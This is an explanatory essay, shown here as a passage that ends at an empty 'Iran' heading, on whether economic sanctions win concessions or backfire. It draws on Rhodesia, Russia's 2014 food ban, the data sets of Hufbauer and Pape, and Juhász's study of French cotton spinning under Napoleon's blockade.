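# When Economic Sanctions Backfire: Import Substitution, Rally Effects and the Case of Frontier AI

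## What are sanctions meant to do, and what counts as backfire?

Economic sanctions are limits on trade, finance or travel that one state or coalition (the sender) imposes to change, punish or constrain the conduct of another (the target). Embargoes and boycotts are much older than the term "sanctions", which came into public use only in the twentieth century, when the League of Nations and then the United Nations adopted sanctions as a means of pressure short of war. Scholars have disagreed ever since about how often sanctions succeed. A separate question is whether they sometimes backfire, leaving the target further from the sender's aim than it would have been without them.

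Russia's food ban raised the question of what counts as backfire. Western governments had imposed sanctions over the crisis in Ukraine, and on 7 August 2014 Russia replied with a counter-sanction, a restriction that a target imposes in return. For one year, it would import no meat, dairy, fruit or vegetables from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia or Norway. *The Russian embargo is affecting Russia* (2014), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, forecast heavy costs for Russia itself, which depended on imported food. President Vladimir Putin said the ban created "more competitive conditions" for Russian farmers, according to *Import ban creates more opportunities for Russian commodity producers* (2014), a report by the state news agency TASS.

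### From loss to concession

Most sanctions are meant to work in steps. Stopping trade or finance deprives the target's economy of something it needs, which puts political pressure on the government. The government then makes a concession, meaning that it changes its policy towards what the sender demanded, because conceding now seems less harmful than holding out.

Accounts differ on how sanctions put pressure on a government. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, argue that a poorer regime has less to spend on buying off rivals and repressing opponents, so its survival is in doubt. The more popular account is that citizens who feel enough "bite" will make the authorities change course or throw them out. The Sanctions and Security Research Project describes this as an assumption and notes that analysts have long thought it naive. In either account,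 the sender may not have to impose the sanctions. The game-theoretic model in *Sanctions* shows that a threat can be enough, provided that the penalty depends on what the target does next.

The classic criticism of the chain is *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), by the peace researcher Johan Galtung, which examined the case of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Ian Smith's white minority government had declared independence from Britain in November 1965. Britain imposed sanctions immediately, and the United Nations made them mandatory the next year. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, thought Rhodesia would capitulate within "weeks". Smith lasted another fourteen years (Wallensteen 2000, *A Century of Economic Sanctions*).

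Galtung gathered his material in January 1966, two months after the declaration. Shops in the capital, Salisbury, displayed posters of Rhodesians in uniform tightening their belts. The railways were switching from diesel engines back to steam because the country had its own coal. Petrol came in by road from South Africa and Mozambique, about 150,000 litres a day by one newspaper's count, or half of normal consumption. Galtung also noticed that Smith's white opponents were losing standing. They were mostly bankers, industrialists, lawyers, teachers and journalists, the people a sender might expect to carry the pressure to the government. Farmers were gaining standing because they would have to feed the country in a crisis, and they tended to support Smith.

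From this he drew a general objection to the theories he called naive, which assume that hardship wears a society down. He argued that hardship may pull a society together first and divide it "only later – perhaps much later, or even never" (quoted in Jentleson 2000, *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*). So the middle link of the chain can work in reverse, with a real loss leaving the government stronger.

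Galtung acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He relied on his own observation and on informal interviews, mostly with businessmen and politicians, and he wrote before anyone knew the outcome. White rule ended in 1979, and Jentleson gives the sanctions some of the credit, alongside a guerrilla war, which complicates a strong reading of Galtung's argument. Schneider, who has tested several of Galtung's hypotheses against sanctions from 1949 to 2023, suggests that the poor record of sanctions during the Cold War may partly explain Galtung's pessimism. The part of his argument that holds up best is the modest claim that economic loss alone is not enough to predict the political result.

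### What senders want

The chain matters only to a sender that wants to compel a change of policy. Other senders want to deny the target a capability, and they can succeed without changing its mind, so long as it cannot get the goods. They usually use export controls, which are rules that bar the sale of specified goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Jentleson's definition of sanctions covers both purposes, since it includes attempts to influence behaviour and to limit military capabilities, but success has to be measured differently for each. Denial is judged largely by how long it delays the target. Wallensteen cites one study of the American-led strategic embargo on the Soviet bloc which found that it may have slowed Soviet development by half a year at most. That is a small delay for decades of effort, but a measure that counted only changes in Moscow's policy would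 miss it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives technology denial its own chapter in its report on sanctions, separate from the embargo cases.

A sender may also hope to deter other governments from doing the same thing, or to show that it takes a norm seriously. Galtung wrote of a "clear signal" of disapproval. Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, goes further and argues that senders often want retribution for what the target has done, whatever it does next. On that view, governments keep using sanctions that seldom change policy because changing policy is only part of their aim.

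Wallensteen is wary of this defence, with some reason. A government that fails to get what it demanded can always say afterwards that it meant to send a message, or point to the damage done to the target's economy. He also doubts that the wider aims can succeed on their own. In the African wars of the 1990s, arms embargoes on one country did little to deter leaders in others, and he concludes that sanctions deter others only if they have a record of changing their targets' conduct. He would instead judge sanctions by the demands the sender made at the start. This is a sensible rule for sanctions meant to compel, but Jentleson observes that the aim a government stresses in its speeches is sometimes the one it cares about least.

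### What a target can do

Instead of conceding, a target can endure the loss and keep its policy. Most governments under sanctions try to reduce the loss. One way is import diversion, which means buying the same or similar goods from another country or through intermediaries. Jentleson calls trade with alternative partners historically the most frequent reason sanctions fail. Rhodesia relied heavily on import diversion. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) thought its economy would collapse under a complete blockade, but that nobody could impose one while South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique lay on its borders.

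Import substitution means making at home what the country used to buy abroad. Sanctions encourage it as a tariff does, by keeping foreign competitors out. According to Jentleson, Rhodesia's range of domestic manufactures went from 602 products before sanctions to 3,837 five years later. Businesses tend to combine import substitution with finding new foreign suppliers. On the day Russia announced its food ban, a manager at the retail chain X5 told The Moscow Times (2014) that the company would depend largely on local producers and also look for suppliers in countries the ban did not cover.

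The posters Galtung saw are an example of political mobilisation. A government may try to blame foreigners for hardship, and the foreign pressure may increase its support, which is called a rally effect. Attempts to shift blame are much easier to document than rally effects. In late August 2014, The Moscow Times' *Most Russians Support Food Import Ban, Poll Shows* (2014) reported 84 per cent support for the ban. That figure came from a state-run pollster and covered only one retaliatory measure. It cannot show a rally because it includes no comparison with opinion before the sanctions.

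Mobilisation and import substitution went together in Rhodesia, but sanctions can produce the first without the second. Galtung (2006), in *Economic sanctions*, written in 1993, describes this happening in Serbia in the early 1990s, under United Nations sanctions over the war in Bosnia. Government and opposition alike treated the sanctions as unjust, and the public blamed the Security Council for its hardships. Yet Serbia smuggled in what it lacked, because people wanted foreign goods, smuggling paid faster, and new factories looked like a bad investment when the sanctions were expected to be short. Galtung thought the leadership was wasting an opportunity, and remarked that the country should have had a booming pharmaceutical industry by then.

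The reverse is just as easy to imagine. When foreign cheese disappears from the shops, a dairy has a reason to make more, whether or not its owner supports the president.

Neither response amounts to backfire. Home-made substitutes usually cost more or work less well, or the country would have been making them already, and Broadberry and Harrison stress that countermeasures that blunt sanctions also burden the target. As for mobilisation, the government in Belgrade accepted the Dayton Accords on Bosnia two years after Galtung wrote. Wallensteen thinks it reasonable to count the sanctions among the causes of that decision, along with military defeats and an air campaign. He also suspects that the regime was under more domestic pressure in 1995 than people readily admit. If so, the unity Galtung described was either weaker than it looked or shorter-lived.

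### The test for backfire

Jentleson uses "backfiring" for one specific drawback of sanctions, the strengthening of a people's will to resist. A wider test, based on the sender's aim, is more helpful for judging a policy. Sanctions have backfired if, at a given date, the target's conduct is further from that aim than it would have been had the sender done nothing. If it is equally far, they have merely failed. If it is closer, they have helped, even when the target has conceded nothing in public.

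The best-known attempt to score sanctions does not distinguish between sanctions that did nothing and sanctions that made matters worse. Jentleson explains that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave each case a mark from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got its way and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two marks and counted 9 or more as success. The lowest mark for contribution stands for "zero or negative", so it covers both kinds of case.

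Nobody observes D₀. The figure of 3,837 products for Rhodesia comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the country's factories would surely have added some product lines without sanctions. Even the growth that sanctions did cause does not measure backfire, because the sender's aim was to end Smith's rebellion, not to limit how many goods Rhodesia made. Jentleson sees substitution as one reason the sanctions took so long to help bring the regime down, which is a slower success rather than a backfire. Russian cheese is a poor measure of backfire too, because Western governments were not trying to stop Russia from making it, and Moscow itself shut out the competition.

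Claims from inside the target need particular care, because people under sanctions have a motive to believe that the pressure is doing them good. Galtung found that stories of sanctions backfiring were very popular in Rhodesia, where one letter to a Salisbury newspaper traced Germany's rocket programme to the Treaty of Versailles. Official forecasts can be similarly optimistic. In TASS's *Sanctions against Russia pose threat to food security*, the Russian agriculture minister expected farm output to rise by 281 billion roubles within eighteen months, more or less automatically, as imports fell. An agricultural economist quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Farmers Will Need Years to Fill Gaps Left by Food Ban* thought that raising production would take at least five years, substantial investment and good policy. Neither prediction is evidence that the sanctions had an effect.

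The comparison covers both how much effort the target puts into the disputed policy and how much capacity it has to carry that policy out. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose a café plays loud music on Saturday nights through speakers it rents from a neighbour, who wants quiet and stops renting them out. Each cell below compares what the café does next with what it would have done if the neighbour had kept renting them out.

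| | Less capacity | More capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Less effort** | The café drops its music nights and has no speakers. | The café buys its own, louder speakers, but plays only once a month to keep the peace. |
| **More effort** | The owner is furious and adds Friday nights, with only a kitchen radio to play. | The owner buys louder speakers and plays on Fridays and Saturdays. |

The neighbour has what he wanted in the top left cell and has made things worse in the bottom right. The other two depend on his aim. If he wanted to compel the café to play less, the monthly concert is a success, though he will have nothing to withhold next time. If he wanted to deny it the means to make noise, the same concert is a backfire, and the furious owner with the radio is a partial success. If the café rents identical speakers from someone else and plays on as before, the refusal has failed without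 backfiring.

Timing also matters. The refusal may look effective in March, when the café has no speakers, and foolish in June, when it has better ones. If the owner ordered the new speakers before the quarrel began, the neighbour's refusal did not cause the purchase.

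## How often do sanctions win concessions, and when do governments refuse?

Published estimates of how often sanctions succeed run from about 5 per cent to more than half. They differ because researchers use different lists of cases and disagree about what counts as success. Nearly all of the researchers count concessions, so a low figure means that sanctions often fail, but it does not mean that they backfire.

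### Counting the successes

The best-known success rate for sanctions is 34 per cent, from the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). The book examines 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and counts 204 results, because some cases had several targets or goals. It multiplies two scores for each result and counts a product of at least 9 out of 16 as a success, which 70 of the results achieved.

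Hufbauer and colleagues explain that a score of 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly achieved. But they judge sanctions by what leaders say they want from the target, so a symbolic measure that changes nothing abroad counts as a failure even if it is popular at home. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Hufbauer gives the example of Ronald Reagan's sanctions on the Soviet Union after its fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Informed officials expected little from them. Cases like this lower the success rate, but they are poor evidence about sanctions that the sender intended to have a real effect on the target.

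The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that 34 per cent was far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes in the previous edition, which covered 115 cases up to 1990 and also reported a 34 per cent success rate. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, if it did so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and if no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met these conditions. He attributed 18 of the others to force, including coups sponsored by foreign governments. He found no meaningful concession in 8, classed 6 as commercial disputes, such as a quarrel over the price of copper, and could not settle the remaining 3. He also removed cases that he thought did not belong on the list, which left 5 successes in 85, or 6 per cent.

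Much of the gap comes from how each side treats mixed causes. In 1956 the United States put economic pressure on Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt, and they did. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored this as a success. Pape credits a Soviet threat of nuclear attack and cites evidence that Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, gave way mainly because he feared a general nuclear war. But Britain was also short of dollars and needed American help to defend the pound. If both pressures mattered, all the credit goes to the more credible one under Pape's third condition, whereas the older scale allows partial credit for sanctions. The two sides disagree about Rhodesia for the same reason, since Pape attributes the end of white rule to the guerrilla war.

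Pape asked what sanctions can achieve on their own, so his count is the more relevant one for a government that hopes to avoid using force, and less useful to one that intends to combine sanctions with military pressure. The 6 per cent figure does not apply to export controls meant only to deny a capability, because Pape does not regard those as coercion and excludes them.

The newer TIES data, described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), include threats as well as imposed sanctions. Of the 1,412 cases, the sender imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in 567. Almost half the cases, 672, are purely trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. The coders could establish an outcome for 1,024 cases, and the other 388 are either unfinished or unclear. The success rate depends on which outcomes count as success and how those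 388 cases are treated.

| What counts as success | Successes | Rate if the 388 count as failures | Rate if the 388 are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, wholly or in part | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives way, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The coders judge that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Counting all 388 as failures may understate the success rate, since some senders may have got their way without anyone recording it. Leaving them out probably overstates it, because in an unfinished case the target has not yet given way. The highest rate also includes every negotiated settlement as a success for the sender, even though the sender may have made concessions too. No outcome code covers targets that moved further from the sender's aim, so the codes can't be used to count backfires.

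The Global Sanctions Data Base covers a longer period, with 1,325 sanctions from 1950 to 2022. It sorts them by nine objectives, such as ending a war or restoring democracy, and grades their outcomes largely from official statements. Governments seldom announce that their own sanctions have failed, so these grades probably overstate how often sanctions succeed.

### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

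A government that would give in under sanctions has good reason to do so as soon as it believes the threat, because it can then keep its trade. Sanctions therefore fall largely on governments that have already refused, along with some that had no warning or thought the sender was bluffing. Researchers call this a selection effect, and it means that imposed sanctions are mostly hard cases.

In the TIES data, 262 of the 576 cases that ended in a concession or settlement did so before the sender had imposed anything. Leaving out the cases that never went beyond threats makes sanctions look only slightly less successful. If unknown outcomes count as failures, senders got a concession or settlement in 41 per cent of all cases, 37 per cent of the 845 cases in which they imposed sanctions, and 46 per cent of those in which they only made threats. The comparison is crude because it mixes tariff disputes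 with wars and ignores differences between the governments concerned.

Some of the effect of sanctions threats never appears in the data. American law threatens sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism, and most states never do. Morgan and colleagues record a case only when a government breaks such a law or receives an explicit threat. They point out that counting every law-abiding state as a success would vastly overstate what threats achieve. The rule is reasonable, but it leaves out governments that considered breaking the law and decided against it.

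*Success of economic sanctions threats* (2021) used the TIES data and found that threats become much more effective as the likely cost to the target rises. Threats also become more effective relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty between the two governments, which the researchers estimated from alliance networks. This fits the selection argument, since a target that knows the sender well is less likely to mistake a real threat for a bluff.

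Because of the selection effect, the long embargo on Cuba does not prove that economic pressure never works. Successful threats are less memorable, and they might stop succeeding if senders never punished a refusal. But the selection effect is a poor justification for any particular embargo. Once a target has refused a credible threat, the sender knows it faces a hard case and should judge its chances by the success rate of imposed sanctions.

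A government that appears to yield to a threat may never have planned to defy it, so not every such case should count as a success. One of the five cases Pape accepted as successes was El Salvador's 1987 agreement not to release three prisoners convicted by its courts of murdering Americans, though he found no evidence that the government had wanted to release them.

Selection probably continues after sanctions begin, because the more willing targets settle early. In Pape's recount, the eight cases in which sanctions succeeded or may have succeeded lasted 14 months on average. About half of all TIES cases ended within a year. A sender whose sanctions have run for several years is therefore probably facing a more stubborn target, and has less reason to expect that more time will bring concessions.

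### Why a government may prefer to suffer

Economic damage alone is a poor guide to which governments will hold out. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins with two cases in which the milder sanctions had more success. In August 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. Every major trading partner cooperated and Iraq lost roughly half its pre-war national product, but its army stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel because the government of Yitzhak Shamir was building housing in the occupied territories. Washington acted alone, the economic damage was far smaller, and nobody threatened force. Shamir refused to stop building and lost the June 1992 election, a defeat both countries attributed partly to the dispute. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to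 freeze new settlements.

Drezner argues that a concession can harm the target long after the dispute ends. It may give the sender a material advantage, such as territory, and it gives the target a reputation for backing down. Both matter a great deal to a government that expects many more disputes with the sender, but much less to one that regards the sender as a friend. Drezner calls these beliefs about future disputes "conflict expectations."

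A simplified rule, which leaves out much of Drezner's own model, captures the main idea. The target concedes if

D > V + pR

Here D is the damage from sanctions if the target holds out, and V is the value it places on the disputed policy, including how giving it up would affect public opinion of its leader. The chance of future conflict with the sender is p, and R is the loss the target would then suffer because conceding had made it look weak or strengthened a rival. D, V and R are on the same scale.

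Suppose that V is 4, R is 10 and D is 8. If the sender is an ally and p is only 0.1, the target loses 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 by conceding and 8 under sanctions, so it concedes. If the sender is a rival and p is 0.7, the target loses 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11 by conceding, so it refuses to give up the same policy under the same sanctions. With these values of V, R and D, the target refuses when p is above 0.4.

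A sender facing the rival can change the result by raising the damage above 11 or by persuading the target that giving way now will not lead to further demands. But sanctions may make the target expect more conflict. If p was 0.3 when the sender made its threat, the target's loss from conceding would have been 7, and it should have yielded. If the way the sender applies the pressure raises p to 0.5, that loss rises to 9 and the target holds out.

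Senders have conflict expectations too. Drezner's paradox is that these make them most eager to sanction the governments least likely to concede. A government that expects conflict with a rival cares about which of them comes out ahead, so it is willing to impose sanctions even at considerable cost to itself. It tends not to sanction an ally unless the ally would suffer much more than it would. Drezner predicts only minor concessions from a rival if the two sides' costs are similar, moderate concessions if the rival would lose far more, and significant concessions from an ally in the few cases where the sender goes ahead. He argues that writers who concentrate on famous embargoes miss these less dramatic successes between allies.

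Hufbauer and colleagues scored sanctions as successful in 46 per cent of cases when relations had been cordial beforehand, 33 per cent when they had been neutral, and 19 per cent when they had been hostile. Only nine cases with hostile relations counted as successes, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it.

The pattern does not prove that conflict expectations are the cause. Friends usually trade more with each other and are more likely to receive aid, so they also have more to lose. Under the rule, a friendly target may yield because p is low, because D is high, or both. Iraq and Israel also differ in V. Giving up Kuwait would have been a far greater sacrifice for Saddam Hussein than halting new settlements was for an incoming Israeli government that had campaigned against Shamir, so comparing the two cases cannot isolate the effect of p.

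The Iraqi case also looks less clear-cut now than when Drezner wrote. He reported that sanctions alone had produced no significant concessions, and that Iraq had given ground only under military threat. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of the banned weapons, so Iraq had given up more than its defiance suggested. The finding doesn't show how much of this was due to sanctions rather than to the 1991 war and the weapons inspections that followed. It does show how a government worried about looking weak might comply in substance while refusing to be seen complying.

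### What improves the odds

Larger demands should succeed less often, because they raise V. In the 2007 edition, senders succeeded in 51 per cent of cases when they wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and in about 30 per cent when they wanted a change of regime or another major policy change. The previous edition showed the opposite, with success rates of 33 per cent for modest changes and 52 per cent for attempts to destabilise a government. The categories had changed between the editions, as "destabilisation", with 21 cases, became "regime change and democratisation", with 80. Even so, the reversal means the finding is not very secure.

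Other evidence supports the later version. When Hufbauer and colleagues used statistical models to account for several factors at once, the difficulty of the goal still mattered. Three of the five successes that Pape accepted involved issues he calls trivial, such as Canada's agreement not to move its embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem. It is reasonable to believe that small demands are easier to win, but 51 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the odds.

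The cost to the target is one of the more reliable predictors of success in the models of Hufbauer and colleagues. But Pape found no statistically significant link between the loss of national product and success among his 85 cases. His test was weak because it included only five clear successes, so even a real link would be hard to detect.

Sanctions that cause heavy economic losses can still fail, as they did in Iraq. The losses may fall on people who have little influence over the government, which is one reason why political pressure does not rise in step with national losses.

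In the TIES data, under the strict definition of success, multilateral sanctions worked in 51 per cent of the cases with a known outcome and unilateral ones in 31 per cent. This comparison does not control for other factors. Multilateral sanctions became more common after the Cold War, and successes rose over the same years, so timing may explain part of the gap. Hufbauer and colleagues found that international cooperation made little difference when the goal was modest. For major goals, such as the surrender of territory, it was present in far more successes than failures.

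A coalition might help because a target can easily replace one supplier of an ordinary product, and Drezner notes that senders need to control more than half the supply to affect the price much. Yet each new member is also tempted to keep trading while the others give up theirs. International organisations may reduce that temptation by making defection more visible and embarrassing. According to PoliSciData, a website on political science research, one explanation that Bapat and Morgan tested in an earlier study was that success depends on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an institution is involved. If that is right, a coalition's effectiveness depends on much more than its size.

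Third countries can help the target as well as the sender. Helping the target reduces D in the rule, and if D falls far enough, holding out becomes the better choice. Rhodesia's neighbours gave it such help, and Russia now has an alternative supplier in China. In 1996 the United States passed a law that threatened sanctions on foreign firms investing in Iranian oil and gas. It then waived them for European companies, and Iran kept receiving Western capital and oilfield technology. The problem is worse when the target exports oil, because it can sell to almost anyone.

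The cross-national evidence on third-country help is weaker than these cases suggest. Hufbauer and colleagues looked at help from the sender's political rivals, whom researchers call "black knights". They found that when the sender's goal was modest, rivals stepped in less often and their help made little discernible difference. But a target does not need a powerful protector if private traders will sell it what it wants, and a measure of help from rival governments would miss most of that trade. The weak statistical result therefore does not show that alternative suppliers are unimportant.

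The effect of regime type is harder to judge because it varies with the demand. Overall, Hufbauer and colleagues counted successes in 28 per cent of cases against autocracies, 34 per cent against mixed regimes and 47 per cent against democracies. The gap between autocracies and democracies was wider for modest demands (39 versus 69 per cent) and wider still for attempts to change the government or its form. For other major policy changes, however, sanctions succeeded most often against mixed regimes, at 67 per cent, compared with 29 per cent against democracies.

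Pape thinks that democratisation gives citizens a personal attachment to national goals, which would make them readier to bear hardship, so democracies may not always be easier targets. Judging by the figures, this may depend on what the sender demands. Voters who would not accept hardship to keep one person in prison might accept a great deal of it to keep a province.

### Which findings hold up

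Results like these can change with the statistical model, even when the cases stay the same. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, reanalysed the older data with a different method and found problems that significantly affected Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's advice to policymakers.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used the TIES data to analyse threats and imposed sanctions separately, and checked whether each factor still predicted success when the model was altered. According to PoliSciData's *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages*, two factors did so at both stages: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs for the target.

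The evidence is therefore strongest for severe costs, which matter in both large datasets but not in Pape's recount. The evidence for institutions is strong in the TIES data but depends more on the goal of the sanctions in the older study. Small demands and friendly relations both help in the 2007 models, although friendship is hard to separate from trade. The findings on regime type vary more with the kind of demand. For third-country help, case histories are a better guide than cross-national averages.

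Even a reliable predictor leaves much unexplained. Elliott acknowledges in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases in her team's data differ greatly and that the models omit much of what drives foreign policy. She reports that the models' pseudo R-squared, a rough measure from 0 to 1 of how much better a model fits the results than one with no explanatory factors, is below 0.25. She and her co-authors advise readers to treat their findings as general indicators, because the outcome of a particular case may depend on the personalities involved or on luck.

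## When does a cut-off lead a country to make the goods itself?

A target that can't find another foreign supplier may limit its losses by making the goods itself. Most import substitution is an ordinary business decision, in which a firm makes the goods if it can sell them for more than they cost to make. Sanctions can make that possible by removing cheaper foreign competitors, but they can also prevent it by cutting off the machines and materials the firm needs.

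### From a higher price to a new factory

Suppose a farm pump costs 100 to import and a domestic firm could make one for 130, so farmers import their pumps. If the exporting country then stops selling them, but a dealer in a third country offers the same model for 115, farmers will buy from the dealer. The cut-off has raised the price by 15, but the domestic firm still has no customers.

If that route closes as well, the price can rise to 150, the point at which farmers in this example stop buying. The home firm can then make pumps for 130 each and earn a profit of up to 20 on each one. If other firms enter, competition will push the price back towards 130.

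But imported motors and seals account for 40 per cent of the firm's cost, or 52, and the sanctions raise their price by half, to 78. The other costs are still 78, so the pump now costs 156 to make, which is more than any farmer will pay. The firm could have gone ahead only if the price of the parts had risen by less than about 38 per cent. Home production therefore does best when the finished product is hard to get but the parts are not, so a loosely enforced embargo may encourage more of it than a strict one.

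The firm also needs workers who know how to make pumps, enough customers to keep the plant busy, and money to build it before selling anything. Suppose parts are still cheap, and the plant costs 60 for each pump it can make in a year. At a margin of 20 per pump, the firm needs three years to earn that back, before interest. It will not build if it expects foreign pumps to return in two years. In his 1993 essay on sanctions, Galtung gave this risk as one reason why new factories looked like a bad investment in Serbia. A government can make the investment more attractive by promising a tariff after the sanctions end, or by paying for the plant itself.

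The country loses from making pumps at home even when the firm makes a profit. It now spends 130 on a pump it used to import for 100, and farmers who would have paid 110 or 120 go without. If practice lets the firm make pumps for 95 after five years, it will survive when imports return at 100. This is the infant-industry argument for temporary protection. If the firm's costs stay at 130, it will need protection for as long as it exists.

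### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

The infant-industry argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect and usually protect them across the whole country at once. The economist Réka Juhász avoided these problems by studying the Napoleonic Wars. In late 1806, to weaken Britain, Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. He was not trying to help French cotton spinners, whose raw material came from overseas, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. Because France shut out the goods itself, the episode is closer to Russia's 2014 food ban than to a Western export control.

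Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the fact that the blockade affected some parts of France more than others. British traders could no longer ship directly to French ports, so they smuggled goods through Heligoland and Gothenburg in the north and through Gibraltar and Malta in the south. The northern routes were unreliable but the southern ones worked well, so British yarn still reached southern France fairly easily, while northern France, once the closest market, became one of the hardest to supply.

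For each French department (an administrative district), Juhász worked out the cheapest route to London before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. On average, this "effective distance" rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then compared mechanised spinning in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, using the equation

S_it = α_i + δ_t + γ ln D_it + ε_it

S_it is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants in department i in year t, and D_it is the effective distance to London. α_i absorbs permanent differences between departments, δ_t absorbs changes that affected all departments, and ε_it is the remaining variation. Her estimate of γ is 33.11, so doubling the effective distance added about 23 spindles per thousand inhabitants.

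Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. In 1803 the two departments with the most spindles were near Lyon, but by 1812 the top two were on the Channel coast. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British trade, did not shift in the same way. That makes it less likely that some other effect of the wars moved industry north.

Juhász compared regions, so we cannot tell from her estimate how much of the nearly fourfold national increase the blockade caused. Some of the north's gain may have come at the expense of the south, where local prefects reported bankruptcies and, in some cases, blamed foreign yarn. British yarn had become more expensive to import there too, so it is odd that southern firms did so badly. Juhász suggests the price of raw cotton may explain this. French spinners bought cotton from the Levant, Brazil and the United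 States, and its price rose more in France than in Britain. Like the pump maker, they had protection for their product but paid more for their materials.

France had been trying to learn mechanised spinning for decades before the blockade. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The French state sent industrial spies and paid British machine builders to come, and one mill owner in Toulouse recruited twelve engineers from Britain. France obtained the designs but had too few people who knew how to use the machines well. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies to Britain's 18,000, and just before the blockade French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

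Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, reports that Juhász calls the missing skill "tacit knowledge", which people acquire only by doing the work. The blockade gave northern spinners time to acquire it. An early jenny cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, so capital was not much of an obstacle.

The new mills lasted. Juhász estimates that each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The statistical link behind these long-run estimates is weaker than the usual rule of thumb requires, though she gives reasons to trust them. The published version, Juhász (2018), adds that the better-protected regions also had higher industrial output per person, but only until the second half of the century.

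Exports are better evidence than survival at home that the mills could compete, because France kept tariffs on British cotton goods after the wars. Before the wars France imported more cotton goods than it exported. Afterwards its cotton exports grew, both in total and relative to Britain's, and by 1828 they made up 7.5 per cent of all French exports.

In the meantime, French buyers paid high prices. In the northern department of Eure, one common grade of yarn cost two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade. Juhász does not calculate whether the later gains were worth these prices, and she says she is not making a case for protection. She also told Smith that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". France could catch up because working machines already existed in Britain, and the French had seen most of them. The blockade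 is much weaker evidence about products that nobody in the country knows how to make.

### Rhodesia's idle factories

Rhodesia was itself the target of sanctions, and at first sight it is an even stronger case for substitution. Hoogvelt and Child thought the blockade had forced on the country a more successful industrial policy than governments elsewhere had designed for themselves. Manufacturing grew from 16.8 per cent of national output in 1964 to 20.9 per cent in 1970, and the wheat harvest grew from 9,000 tonnes in 1966 to 56,000 in 1971. They argued that the policy worked because the blockade was imperfect, as we would expect from the pump example.

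Where the blockade did keep parts out, production stopped. According to the CIA's *The Republic of Rhodesia* (1970), the car plants in Salisbury and Umtali closed because they could not import body kits. Manufacturing shrank by 11 per cent in 1966, as factories lost their usual suppliers and their sales to Zambia fell sharply. By 1969 it was about 12 per cent larger than in 1965, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same four years, the country's output per person fell from $221 to $215 in constant prices, so manufacturing growth did not make up for losses elsewhere, chiefly in tobacco.

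Much of the industrial recovery used existing factories. *The Rise and Fall of the Rhodesian Economy, 1965-79* (Bond, 1993), a Marxist account, describes heavy investment in the 1950s, when Rhodesia belonged to a federation with what are now Zambia and Malawi. Factories were already running at less than 60 per cent of capacity in 1962, and the federation's breakup in 1963 left Rhodesian industry with more capacity than its customers needed. When sanctions removed foreign competitors, many firms could make new products on the machines they had, so they did not have to predict how long the sanctions would last.

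Bond also cites a study in which Roger Riddell attributed 61 per cent of the growth in Rhodesian manufacturing between 1964 and 1978 to rising demand at home, 30 per cent to import substitution and 9 per cent to exports. Riddell concluded that the main push to replace imports had come before 1965.

These shares show where the extra goods went but not why production grew. Sanctions and exchange controls trapped money inside Rhodesia, and much of it went into houses and factories, so the sanctions may also have caused some of the demand at home. Even so, Riddell's figures make it hard to argue that sanctions created Rhodesian industry.

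The rise to 3,837 product lines looks less impressive given that the list included fifteen kinds of hair shampoo, seven swimming-pool paints, bird seed and lollipop sticks. Rhodesian firms became good at making small batches of many things, mostly for a small and wealthy white population, but they failed to replace imported medicines. After a decade of sanctions, direct imports still made up 35 per cent of manufacturers' materials and parts, down from 42 per cent.

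Between 1974 and 1978, manufacturing output fell by 27 per cent. Riddell blames the guerrilla war, poor harvests, the price of oil and industry's growing need for foreign currency. Bond thinks firms had built too much capacity for a small market. The economists Rob Davies and Colin Stoneman, whom Bond discusses, thought the most profitable substitutions were running out and low black wages had kept the market small. If they were right, the racial order that the sanctions aimed to end also made it harder for the country to cope with the sanctions.

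Sanctions on arms sales, finance and trade overlapped with the war and the oil shock, so nobody can say exactly how much of the slump the sanctions caused. But Rhodesia's record suggests that the first years of import substitution can be misleading, because idle factories can fill gaps quickly. Once those factories are busy, further growth needs new machines, which usually have to come from abroad.

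### Iran's losses and gains

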